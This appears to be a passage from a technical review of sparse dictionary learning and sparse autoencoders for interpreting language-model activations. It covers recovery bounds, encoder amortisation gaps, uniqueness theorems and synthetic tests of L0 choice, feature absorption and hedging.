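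The lower bound is harder to prove because the reading directions can be chosen freely. The proof uses the table of dot products $b_i \cdot w_j$, which has rank at most d. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each reading has to return its own feature. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with a large diagonal and low rank must have a large entry off the diagonal. Applying the theorem to every sufficiently large group of features gives so many interfering pairs that at least one feature has 2k interfering partners, each contributing more than ε/k. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so when those k partners are active together, the feature's reading is wrong by more than ε.

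Adding an offset and an activation function to the reading barely helps. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound, up to constants, for any reading followed by an offset and an increasing function, because if such a function can separate the "on" cases from the "off" cases, a threshold on the dot product can too. This is compatible with the advantage of ReLU in the small networks with two features in one dimension, because that advantage was in average error and the bound is for the worst case.

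The proof also shows that coherence is the wrong test when a separate readout is available. Garg and colleagues construct features whose directions are nearly parallel by adding the same long vector to all of them. Readout directions nearly perpendicular to that vector still recover every feature. This may explain why an SAE's encoder, which reads a feature, and its decoder, which writes it, often assign different directions to the same latent. But the construction needs long vectors. If the feature and readout vectors all have length close to one, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and different features must be almost perpendicular.

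The bounds describe how the number of dimensions needed grows, but their constants make them weak at the sizes used here. For 20 active features and an error of 0.5, the random construction needs about 62,000 dimensions for its guarantee to cover every combination of active features. That is almost four times the number of features (16,384), so each feature could have its own perpendicular direction. With a million features, the construction would need about 88,000 dimensions, far fewer than one per feature. At the same error, the lower bound on reading strengths applies only to dictionaries with more than 20k³ features, where k is the number of active features. For k = 20, that is 160,000 features.

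### Most combinations instead of all

The dot-product calculation suggested that 2,304 dimensions are ample for 20 active features. It disagrees with the worst-case guarantee because it averages over random directions, while the guarantee has to cover the k features that interfere most. Vompa turns the average case into a theorem. Fix a set of k features in advance, draw all the directions at random, and let the strengths be anything up to 1 in size, as long as they don't depend on the directions. Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − η if

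$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\eta}$$

Here d grows in proportion to k. For an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the example needs about 2,400 dimensions at k = 20 and about 12,000 at k = 100. If all combinations had to work, the same increase in k would multiply the required dimensions by 25.

Vompa's theorem also covers noise that is independent of the features. Noise and interference count toward the same error limit, so the theorem allows less noise when a token has many active features.

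The weaker guarantee matters if the network's inputs are not typical. Some combinations of features will fail in any one dictionary, and the theorem only makes them rare among all possible combinations. Features in text do not occur at random. If features with overlapping directions often occur together, as they did in the ReLU networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word statistics, failures could be much more common than the formula suggests. Constructive interference may help instead. Vompa's theorem covers neither case, because it assumes that directions are uniform and independent of the features' strengths.

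### The gap left by an SAE's encoder

Apart from its last step, which sets many activations to zero, an SAE's encoder is a linear readout with learned reading directions, so the guarantees for basis pursuit do not carry over to it. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe the encoder as an approximation to the Lasso, a relative of basis pursuit that allows some reconstruction error:

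$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wa\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

An exact solver treats each activation vector as a new problem, while an SAE amortizes the computation by training one function for all of them. The amortization gap is how much worse the SAE's codes are than the best sparse codes for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

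*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill et al., 2024) proves that an encoder of this kind always has an amortisation gap in compressed sensing, where the sparse code is recoverable in principle. More training data cannot remove the gap, because it comes from the form of the encoder.

This happens with the three directions in the plane. With nonnegative strengths and at most two active features, each point has exactly one sparse code. Feature 1 is active in two of the three wedges, and those two together span 240°. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line, and no half-plane can cover 240°. The encoder will therefore get feature 1 wrong at some points, whatever weights it learns.

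TopK can select the correct features but still get their strengths wrong. At the point $3w_1 + w_2$, the dot products with the three directions are 2.5, −0.5 and −2. Keeping the two largest correctly selects features 1 and 2, but gives them strengths of 2.5 and −0.5 instead of 3 and 1. No choice of encoder weights gives the correct strengths everywhere, because the true strength of feature 1 follows a different linear formula in each of its two wedges.

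Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) solves the example in steps. It selects $w_1$, which has the largest reading, and subtracts 2.5 times that direction. In the remainder, $w_2$ has the largest positive reading, at 0.75. OMP then refits both strengths by least squares, which gives exactly 3 and 1. The encoder in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses plain matching pursuit, which selects and subtracts in the same way but doesn't refit earlier strengths. Subtracting each direction before choosing the next makes the encoder less likely to pick several near-copies of the same direction, so it works better with a coherent dictionary.

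The extra steps slow down encoding. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with OMP on SAEs whose weights follow a restricted pattern of connections. In the sparsest version, the encoder and a one-step form of OMP agreed on about 82% of the active latents. Refitting the strengths reduced the relative error by 0.024 but made encoding 2.6 times slower. For an SAE without the restricted pattern, full OMP was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

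On artificial data the gap can be large. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on vectors built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, using a form of TopK that also allows negative activations. They then measured how far two separately trained SAEs agreed on which latents were active, as the overlap between the two sets divided by their union. The agreement was 0.49 with the SAEs' own encoders and 0.91 when OMP chose the latents from the same dictionaries, so the dictionaries were good but the encoders could not make full use of them. They raised the agreement to 0.997 and almost eliminated the reconstruction error by using an encoder that refines its estimate over five steps and adding a penalty that pushes directions used together towards being perpendicular.

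The same remedy was much less successful on Pythia-160M. Adding the five-step encoder lowered the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement on the active latents fell from 0.53 to 0.38. OMP was no more consistent than the one-pass encoders, and it was considerably less consistent in some versions of the SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find a good solution, since the encoder is expressive enough. Alternatively, real activations may not have a single sparse code under these dictionaries, in which case a stronger solver has no correct answer to find.

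The choice of algorithm also matters. Vompa compared encoders with 32 active latents on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B, measuring how much the model's prediction loss rose when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. The increase was 0.100 with an ordinary TopK encoder and 0.041 with matching pursuit. A third method, which revises all the strengths together at each step, did about as well as TopK when it took four steps and worse when it took sixteen, with an increase of 0.132. Vompa attributes this to a few very large activations, which matching pursuit subtracts first so that they no longer interfere with estimates of the smaller ones. In an image model with more even activations, both iterative methods clearly improved on TopK and differed little from each other.

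Whether an SAE needs a stronger encoder depends on how the network reads its own features. Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder about as powerful as a single network layer. But Vompa points out that a transformer has many layers, and that other researchers have proved transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery. A language model could therefore store features more densely than a one-pass encoder can read. Vompa calls the link to language models speculative, and no one knows how much they use this ability.

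## Theorems for an unknown dictionary: finding the features themselves

An interpretability researcher starts with activation vectors and has to learn the directions from them. Let X be the d × N matrix with N activation vectors as its columns, and let A be the m × N matrix of their coefficients. Then X = WA, and both W and A are unknown. For any invertible m × m matrix M,

$$X = WA = (WM^{-1})(MA)$$

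The mixed directions in $WM^{-1}$ fit the data exactly as well as the true ones, because the coefficients in MA undo the mixing. For two perpendicular features in a plane, M can rotate both axes by 45° or any other angle. More data cannot remove this ambiguity, because the same M works for every vector. The ambiguity exists even when there are fewer features than dimensions, so overcompleteness does not cause it.

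Sparsity rules out nearly all of these mixtures, because most entries of A are zero and mixing its rows makes them nonzero. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the only invertible matrices that keep every k-sparse list of coefficients k-sparse, for k below m, are those that reorder and rescale the entries. These two ambiguities always remain, because the numbering of features is arbitrary and doubling a direction while halving its coefficient leaves their product unchanged.

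When m exceeds d, the coefficients for an alternative dictionary may not be related to the true ones by any single matrix M. A uniqueness theorem has to rule out these alternatives too.

### Rays, planes and the lines where they meet

In the simplest case, only one feature is active at a time. The data points for each feature then lie on a ray from the origin in that feature's direction. Five features in a plane give five rays, so a plot of the data would show all five even though the plane has only two dimensions.

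Hillar and Sommer show that in this case m examples are enough, one for each feature. Suppose each example is also a multiple of a single direction in another dictionary with m directions. Two features cannot be multiples of the same direction, because they would then be parallel to each other. Each of the m features is therefore parallel to a different one of the m directions in the second dictionary.

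The gaps between the rays fill in as more features are active at once. Suppose each of the five features is active independently with probability p. At p = 1%, 98% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so nearly all points lie on the rays. At p = 10% the share is 80%, and at p = 50% it is only 16%, so most points lie between the rays.

Data with several active features can still have a recognizable shape if there are enough dimensions. When two features are active, the activation vector lies in the plane spanned by their directions. In four dimensions, if any four feature directions are linearly independent, two planes that share a feature meet only along that feature's line, and two planes with no feature in common meet only at the origin. Each feature's line is therefore where all the planes that include it meet, even if no input ever activates that feature alone.

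Three dimensions are too few for this. The plane of features 1 and 2 crosses the plane of features 3 and 4 along a line that belongs to no feature, so any vector on that line can be written using either pair. The condition for a known dictionary, that 2k be smaller than the spark, rules out such crossings. The same condition appears in the theorems for an unknown dictionary.

### The classical uniqueness theorems

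Hillar and Sommer assume that the spark of W is above 2k. They then construct

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

k-sparse lists of coefficients whose activation vectors determine both the dictionary and the coefficients, up to reordering and rescaling. The rival dictionary must have m directions and use at most k at a time, but it can otherwise be anything.

A dictionary of m features has $\binom{m}{k}$ possible sets of k features. The construction gives each set $k\binom{m}{k}$ examples, with strengths varied enough that any k examples span the set's subspace. A rival dictionary also has only $\binom{m}{k}$ sets, so at least k examples from the same true set must use the same rival set. Those k examples span k dimensions, the most the rival set can span, so the two sets span the same subspace. Every subspace spanned by k true features is therefore also spanned by k rival features. The hardest step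 is a lemma showing that the subspaces can match in this way only if the individual directions match too.

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein had already proved uniqueness in 2006 with only $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ examples. In Hillar and Sommer's summary, the 2006 theorem requires every input to have exactly k active features and every set of k features to occur in at least k + 1 examples. The strengths must also vary enough that k + 1 examples from one set span k dimensions, while k + 1 examples from different sets span k + 1. Any alternative dictionary has to satisfy the same conditions, including the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer's own theorem drops these restrictions on the alternative dictionary, and with random strengths it also needs only $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ examples.

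Both theorems assume exact data. In 2019, Charles Garfinkle and Hillar studied noisy signals, where it also matters whether the dictionary is stable, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the directions.

The theorems' guarantees require a manageable number of examples only for tiny dictionaries. With ten features, two active at a time, there are 45 possible pairs, so 135 random examples are enough, or 4,050 in the version that works for every suitable dictionary. With 16,384 features, 20 active at a time, there are about 10⁶⁶ possible sets, far more than the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues had. Fewer examples might still be enough, but the theorems don't guarantee it at the scale of a language model.

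An experiment on photographs suggests that far less data can be enough. Hillar and Sommer describe earlier work in which researchers used a random matrix to compress 256-pixel image patches to 128 numbers each, then learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed data alone. The learned directions looked like noise, but correlating the learned coefficients with the original patches recovered the localized, oriented patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs. The compression had preserved the coefficients, as the theory predicts for sparse data.

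### What the data have to contain

The requirement that every set of k features occur is too strong for text, where most combinations never appear. Some missing combinations are harmless, but others leave the feature directions undetermined, no matter how sparse the features are.

The clearest case is a pair of features that always occur together. Every input that contains either feature then involves the plane spanned by their directions, and nothing in the data singles out two particular lines in that plane. If coefficients can have either sign, any two independent directions in the plane work equally well. If the two features' strengths are also proportional, a single direction can replace both, which makes the description sparser even though the network has two features.

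A hierarchy is a milder case. Suppose "dog" is active only when "animal" is, with strengths $a_D$ and $a_A$ and directions $w_D$ and $w_A$. For any number t,

$$a_A w_A + a_D w_D = (a_A - t\,a_D)\,w_A + a_D\,(w_D + t\,w_A)$$

The right-hand side uses a different direction for "dog" and gives the same activation vector. If both coefficients were positive and t is negative, both stay positive. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) point out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the data then do not determine the direction, but still determine which inputs each feature is active on.

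An L1 penalty favors positive t, because moving some of "animal" into the "dog" direction lowers the sum of the coefficients. The length of a sum of two vectors is less than the sum of their lengths unless they point in the same direction. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1 on dogs. The coefficients sum to 2 with separate latents, but a single latent for the combined direction has a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The "animal" latent is then inactive on dogs and fires only on other animals, which researchers call feature absorption.

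Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition of this kind without assuming anything about how the data arose. He studies dictionaries that minimize the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with nonnegative coefficients and an ideal encoder. For two latents with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, consider the inputs on which latent 1 is off, and let $\bar a_2$ be latent 2's average activation over all inputs. If latent 2 is sometimes off, a dictionary can be optimal only if

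$$\min\left(\frac{a_2}{\bar a_2} - 1\right) \;\le\; -\,w_1 \cdot w_2 \;\le\; \max\left(\frac{a_2}{\bar a_2} - 1\right)$$

where the minimum and maximum run over those inputs. If latent 1 is "animal" and latent 2 is "dog", then $a_2$ is zero on all of them. Both bounds equal −1, so the two directions would have to be identical. An optimal latent therefore never fires only while another is active. When a large SAE has no general "animal" latent, the penalty may be the reason, and the network may well have such a feature.

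Independent sparse features easily satisfy Dorrell's condition. When one is off, the other still ranges from zero to its largest values, which are far above its average, so the condition holds at any angle between their directions. Two strongly correlated features can also satisfy it if they are sometimes off together and each sometimes fires strongly without the other.

The directions must also be well spread. As with a known dictionary, the spark condition is enough only for exact data, so theorems about approximate recovery limit how closely the directions may align.

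### Opposite answers for sparse autoencoders

The classical theorems do not establish whether training an SAE will find the unique dictionary. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a modified training method finds it. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the features unless the features are extremely sparse.

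Chen and colleagues assume that each input has at most a fixed number of active features, with nonnegative strengths that are not too small on average, and that the directions of different features have cosine similarities close to zero. They also assume that, among the inputs that contain one feature, any other feature appears in a share far below $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of features. With 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt{m}$ is 0.8%. If each input has twenty active features chosen at random, the condition holds, because any two features appear together in only about 0.1% of the inputs that contain one of them. But one feature that fires on 10% of tokens breaks the condition, because it accompanies unrelated features about 10% of the time.

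Under these conditions, certain weighted averages of the inputs are close to the individual feature directions. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that the smallest dictionary satisfying the conditions is unique up to small errors. The number of features does not have to be known in advance. A larger dictionary may split a feature into several directions, but a positive combination of these gives back the original direction.

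The training method controls how often each latent fires by lowering its encoder offset when it fires too often and raising the offset when it almost never fires. The proof covers a simplified version with random feature directions, a fixed negative offset and latents that learn independently of each other. In this version, every feature has some latent whose direction becomes almost parallel to it within a fixed number of training steps.

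The firing density must be well above 1/m but well below both d/m and roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, with a stricter limit when feature strengths vary. For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, this means a density well above 0.006% and well below 0.8%. A latent therefore learns best when it fires somewhat more often than its feature occurs.

The proof also requires about $m\,(1/p)^k$ latents if the k active features are equally strong and p is the latents' firing density. With three active features and a density of 1%, that is a million latents per feature. Simulations by Chen and colleagues succeeded with at most about three per feature. The proof does not account for the fact that once one latent in an ordinary SAE has learned a feature, the remaining reconstruction error no longer contains it, which discourages other latents from learning it again. Simulation results agreed better with the limit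 on co-occurrence. With 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active at a time, recovery dropped sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached $1/\sqrt{m}$, here 6%.

Cui and colleagues study an SAE whose encoder and decoder use the same directions, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. They assume that the features are independent and that those sharing dimensions form antipodal pairs or polygons, as in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. They derive that the true directions are then an optimal dictionary, although the SAE's activations can still be badly wrong.

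In their first example, feature 1 has its own dimension, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2 was the strongest, but the SAE makes it less than half as strong as feature 1, and feature 3 disappears. In their second example, three features point 120° apart and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

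The SAE's encoder causes only part of this error. In the first example, the activation vector contains only the difference between features 2 and 3, so no method could recover both. In the second, the same point also equals 0.4 times the first direction plus 0.2 times the second. A perfect sparse solver would return that description, which includes feature 2 but still misses feature 3.

The two papers also define success differently. Chen and colleagues require only the right directions. The SAE in Cui and colleagues' examples has the right directions but the wrong activations, because several features fire at once and their directions overlap by as much as −1. Chen and colleagues rule out such overlaps by assuming nearly perpendicular directions. They also use a negative offset, which suppresses small amounts of interference and which Cui and colleagues' SAE lacks.

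For full recovery, Cui and colleagues' theorem requires the probability that a feature is active to approach zero, so that almost every input with any active feature has exactly one, which is the case of separate rays. For 99% of such inputs to have a single active feature, each of 16,384 independent features could fire on only about one token in 800,000, and 98% of tokens would have no active feature. The theorem also requires that no two directions have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem doesn't cover larger dictionaries.

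Even then, a ReLU alone does not guarantee the uniqueness that Cui and colleagues claim. Suppose four features in a plane point north, east, south and west. An SAE whose four latents point northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest gets every direction wrong but still reconstructs every point perfectly, because each opposite pair of latents captures one coordinate in full. This wrong dictionary uses two latents for a single feature where the true one uses one, so a limit of one active latent would exclude it. An L1 penalty would also favor the true dictionary, since the penalty for a feature of strength 1 is 1 with the true directions and 1.41 with the rotated ones.

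### Perfect reconstruction and dead ends in training

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider family of methods, whose encoder and decoder can have different weights. When features are extremely sparse, the expected error is approximately a sum with one term per feature, and each term measures the SAE's error in reconstructing that feature when it is active alone. This sum is zero exactly when the SAE perfectly reconstructs each feature on its own. With more latents than features, many dictionaries achieve this, including some that contain none of the true directions. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features, even if they are very sparse.

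Training can also stop at a poor solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents, where only one latent may fire at a time. Latent 1 responds equally to both features and outputs their average, while latent 2 never fires. The total error is 1, although zero is possible. As long as latent 1 responds to both features, adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone doesn't lower the error. Latent 2 receives no training signal, so it can't take over one of the features.

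Tang and colleagues think this explains why restarting dead latents during training helps. They also propose fixing some latents to known feature directions, which improved recovery in their experiments. Doing this on a language model requires a reliable source of such directions.

### Where the sum of directions comes from

All of these theorems assume that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026) derive this in *Complete or Sparse* for a network trained as a classifier. In their model, the label depends on the features only through r independent weighted sums, where r can be much smaller than the number of features. An unknown invertible function turns the features into the network's input. If the network's layer has at least r dimensions, then at the optimum the part of the activation vector that affects the classification is a linear function of the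 features.

Training determines this linear function only up to an invertible mixing of its outputs, so the same combinations of features cancel in the learned function and in the original weighted sums. The spark depends only on which combinations cancel. If it is above 2k for the original sums, it is also above 2k for the learned function, and each activation vector has a single k-sparse code.

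The theorem shows that codes are unique when the matrix is known, but a researcher has only the activations. Zhou and Klindt suggest that dictionary learning can find the matrix, and they support this with experiments rather than a proof. Their result also applies to only one source of superposition, in which the task needs just a few combinations of many features. They prove that if the layer has fewer than r dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. A network that is too narrow for its task may therefore not store its features as a sum of directions.

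### When nobody knows the size of the dictionary

The classical theorems compare the true dictionary only with rivals that have the same m and k. For a language model, nobody knows either number, and researchers train SAEs of many sizes. Peng and colleagues therefore let the rival's m and k differ from the true ones. Suppose the true dictionary has m directions with at most k active, and a rival has m′ directions with at most k′ active. Suppose also that both reconstruct every activation vector exactly with nonnegative coefficients, and that both satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property. For the rival, whose directions form the matrix B, this property means that $\lVert Bv \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every 2k′-sparse v and a fixed positive γ.

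For every set of k features, there must also be inputs that activate only features from that set, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of these inputs.

If the rival has the same m and k, it is then identical to the true dictionary, up to reordering. No rival of any size can have k′ below k, and a rival with fewer than m directions must have k′ of at least 2k. For example, if 20 active features are enough for every input, an exact dictionary with even one direction fewer needs at least 40 active directions for some input.

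Three features in a plane, at 0°, 45° and 90°, show that the factor of two can occur. If one feature is active at a time, k is 1. Without the 45° direction, the dictionary can still describe every input, but inputs along 45° now require both remaining directions, so k′ is 2.

The hardest part of the proof is showing that a rival with k′ below 2k has at least m directions. Peng and colleagues link each true direction to the rival directions needed to reconstruct it, and show that every group of true directions is linked to at least as many rival directions. Hall's theorem, a classical result in combinatorics, then implies that each true direction can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival has at least m. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions themselves and used AI to prove the final theorems. They provide checks in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

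The theorem assumes that such a dictionary exists, so it does not show that a language model has one. It also requires exact reconstruction and data that include every combination of k features. SAEs leave some reconstruction error, and they are probably too small to contain every feature. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle addresses that case.

### What an undersized dictionary finds

Consider a dictionary with m′ directions, fewer than the m true features, that uses the correct k. Its reconstruction error must be within a constant factor of the best possible for dictionaries of that size. Suppose also that exactly k features are active on every input, that their strengths vary smoothly over the whole range from 0 to 1, and that no feature nearly always accompanies another. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, with the features numbered from most to least frequent.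 The recovery principle guarantees that the dictionary contains a close match for feature i, in both direction and activation, if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m'+1}^{m} p_j$$

The constant C depends on how close the match has to be, but not on m or m′. The sum on the right is the average number of active features per input that even a dictionary of the m′ most frequent features would miss. A frequent feature is therefore guaranteed a close match when the features left out are rare enough in total. A larger dictionary makes this sum smaller, so it should keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones.

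The proof again uses the subspaces. If the learned dictionary accurately reconstructs inputs that contain a given set of k features, some set of k learned directions must span nearly the same subspace as those features. The individual features can then be found from where such subspaces intersect. Different points in one true subspace could be reconstructed from different sets of learned directions, which complicates the proof, but the limit on how much directions overlap keeps these sets from differing greatly between nearby points.

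The theorem guarantees recovery of only a few features. No frequency can exceed 1, so it guarantees nothing when the sum on the right is above 1/C. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the number of features it covers is proportional to the square root of m′, which is 362 for a dictionary of 131,072. If they fall as $1/i^{1.5}$, the number is proportional to the cube root, which is about 51. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations, and they don't think their bound is tight.

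A related theorem covers hierarchies, which break the rule about features that accompany each other. Suppose "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is. If the dictionary has one latent for these three features, the best direction for it is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal, and it fires on all pets. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. A general latent might therefore disappear as SAEs grow and return in still larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on SAEs of different sizes.

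Dorrell's condition, in contrast, rules out a "dog" latent that fires only together with a "pet" latent. The results differ because the training limits different quantities. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents. If the strengths of "pet" and "dog" vary separately, merging them usually doesn't reduce that number, because the leftover "pet" still needs its own latent. The L1 penalty counts total strength, which merging reduces even when both latents stay active. Recovering a hierarchy should therefore be easier with a TopK SAE than with an L1 SAE, provided that k is large enough.

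### Why the sparsest dictionary is not the goal

Even if sparsity identifies features, a dictionary can be too sparse. Gao and colleagues warned of the extreme case, in which a dictionary merely lists the data because it has so many latents that one is enough for any vector.

The L1 penalty favors this outcome if the dictionary is large enough. Any exact description of x has coefficients that add up to at least the length of x, and a single latent pointing in the direction of x reaches that minimum. Dorrell finds that, in the limit of very wide dictionaries, features keep splitting until each ray of data has its own latent. If features occur one at a time, these rays are the features. If 20 features are active on every token, each ray is a separate combination of features, and the dictionary no longer shows that two tokens share a feature.

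For every possible activation vector in 2,304 dimensions to have a single latent that captures 90% of its squared length, the dictionary would need more than 10¹¹⁵¹ directions. But an SAE only has to cover the vectors that occur in its data, and it can split common combinations with far fewer latents.

Peng and colleagues' theorem excludes the list of data because rich combinations of two or more features lie on infinitely many rays, and a finite dictionary cannot have an exact latent for every ray. Their lower bound on $\lVert Bv \rVert$ also keeps the cosine similarity of any two directions at or below 1 − γ², so the dictionary cannot approximate the rays by packing directions ever more closely. Standard SAE training has no such limit on overlap, and the person training the SAE must choose how many latents there are and how many may be active.

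## Tests on artificial data with known features

Researchers can use artificial data to test what happens when an SAE has the wrong number of latents or the wrong L0. They train the SAE on sums of known feature directions and compare each latent with the feature it should have learned. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main experiments, the features are perpendicular and there are fewer of them than dimensions, so they don't interfere with each other and any errors must have another cause.

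### Too few or too many active latents

The smallest test has five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered the L0 to 1.8. A fractional L0 is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. They started this SAE at the correct solution to rule out an unlucky start, but training still moved it away. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another's features. When the correlations were −0.4, the latents picked up a negative component of feature 0. Without correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as the L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled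 the true features.

The negative components are especially awkward to interpret. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" just because the two rarely occur together. Most pairs of topics rarely occur together, so many latents could be affected.

A larger test has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations. The most frequent feature fires on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 is 11. The results were lopsided:

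| L0 of the SAE | Learned latents |
|---|---|
| 5 | all mix several features, and those for frequent features are worst |
| 11 | all match the true features |
| 18 | some mix features, but many are correct |

These features have a mean density of 22% (11 of 50 active), far above that of typical SAE latents. The test therefore shows that a low L0 can cause mixing, but not how much to expect in a language model.

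### Why training moves away from the true features

Mixing lowers the reconstruction error when the L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the 50 true directions, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained SAE, which mixes features, on 100,000 inputs. The SAE built from the true directions had a squared error of 4.88, and the trained SAE had 2.73. Part of this gap may come from the trained SAE's decoder offset, which can add the average of whatever the SAE leaves out. The SAE built from the true directions had no offset.

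A two-feature example shows how mixing features in one latent can lower an SAE's error. Suppose feature 1 fires alone on 40% of inputs, both features fire on another 40%, and neither fires on the rest. The features are perpendicular, with strength 1, and only one latent may fire at a time. If each latent matches the direction of one feature, the SAE misses a feature whenever both are active, so its average error is 0.4. If the first latent instead combines features 1 and 2 in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the error falls to 0.154. The error falls to zero if one latent represents feature 1 and another represents the sum of both features, although no latent then represents feature 2 by itself.

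For any number of perpendicular features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows. Suppose latent i points along feature i, and we tilt it by a tenth toward feature j. With both strengths close to 1, the effect on the error depends on what feature j is doing when latent i fires:

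- If feature j is active but its own latent is not, the error falls from 1 to about 0.80.
- If feature j is inactive, the error rises from 0 to about 0.01.
- If feature j is active and its own latent fires too, the error rises from 0 to about 0.02.

The error a tilt removes is proportional to the tilt, while the error it adds is proportional to the tilt's square. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rarely feature j goes without a latent.

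The proof explains only positive mixing. The strengths in it are positive, so it always favors a tilt toward the missing feature, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it also covers negative correlations, with the tilt reversed. It also predicts mixing between uncorrelated features, which the experiments did not find. The proof and the experiments probably differ because the SAE in the proof has no offsets. In a trained SAE, the decoder's offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent only has to correct for how far the feature differs from that average when the latent fires. This correction is positive for positively correlated features, negative for negatively correlated features and zero for independent features.

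The result undermines a common way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower error at each L0. In the 50-feature test, the true dictionary had a higher error than the trained SAEs when L0 was below 11, so a training method that found the true features would look worse in that range. Because the true L0 of a language model is unknown, researchers can't tell which part of the plot to trust.

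### Finding the right L0

Starting with too high an L0 is safer than starting too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature data, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. They moved both to the correct L0 of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained them for another 5,000 steps at 11. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. At a low L0, training favors mixed latents, and these seem to be a local minimum that is hard to leave. At a high L0, there is no comparable pressure toward one wrong solution.

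To choose an L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the latents' directions are to each other. For m latents with directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert$$

Coherence, by contrast, depends only on the most similar pair of latents. If the true features are perpendicular and two latents for different features both include a third feature with weight 0.3, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. Mixing one frequent feature into many latents raises the similarity of many pairs.

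In the 50-feature test, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The pattern was broadly the same for JumpReLU SAEs, and a wide range of sparsity penalties gave them an L0 close to 11.

The correct L0 also depends on the number of latents. With 25 latents for the 50 features, an SAE should ideally learn the 25 most frequent features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The measure was again lowest at that L0, and the latents were cleanest near it. But they still contained some of the rarer features, so the right L0 does not fully make up for a dictionary that is too small.

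The measure assumes that the true features have dissimilar directions. The small ReLU networks trained on word statistics gave related words similar directions, and if language models do the same, the dictionary with the least similar directions may not be the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried the measure on Gemma and Llama models. They recommend it mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, because the measure can stay near its minimum over a wide range of L0 values.

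### Hedging: too few latents

When a dictionary has too few latents, a latent may mix in correlated features that have no latent of their own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging* and demonstrate it with two perpendicular features and a single latent. Feature 1 fires on 25% of inputs, and the latent should ideally represent only that feature.

Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 whenever feature 1 is active and is otherwise silent. The decoder's offset then does best by reproducing the average input without feature 1, and the latent by adding the difference between that and the average input with feature 1. The best direction for the latent is therefore

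$$w_1 + (q_{\text{on}} - q_{\text{off}})\,w_2$$

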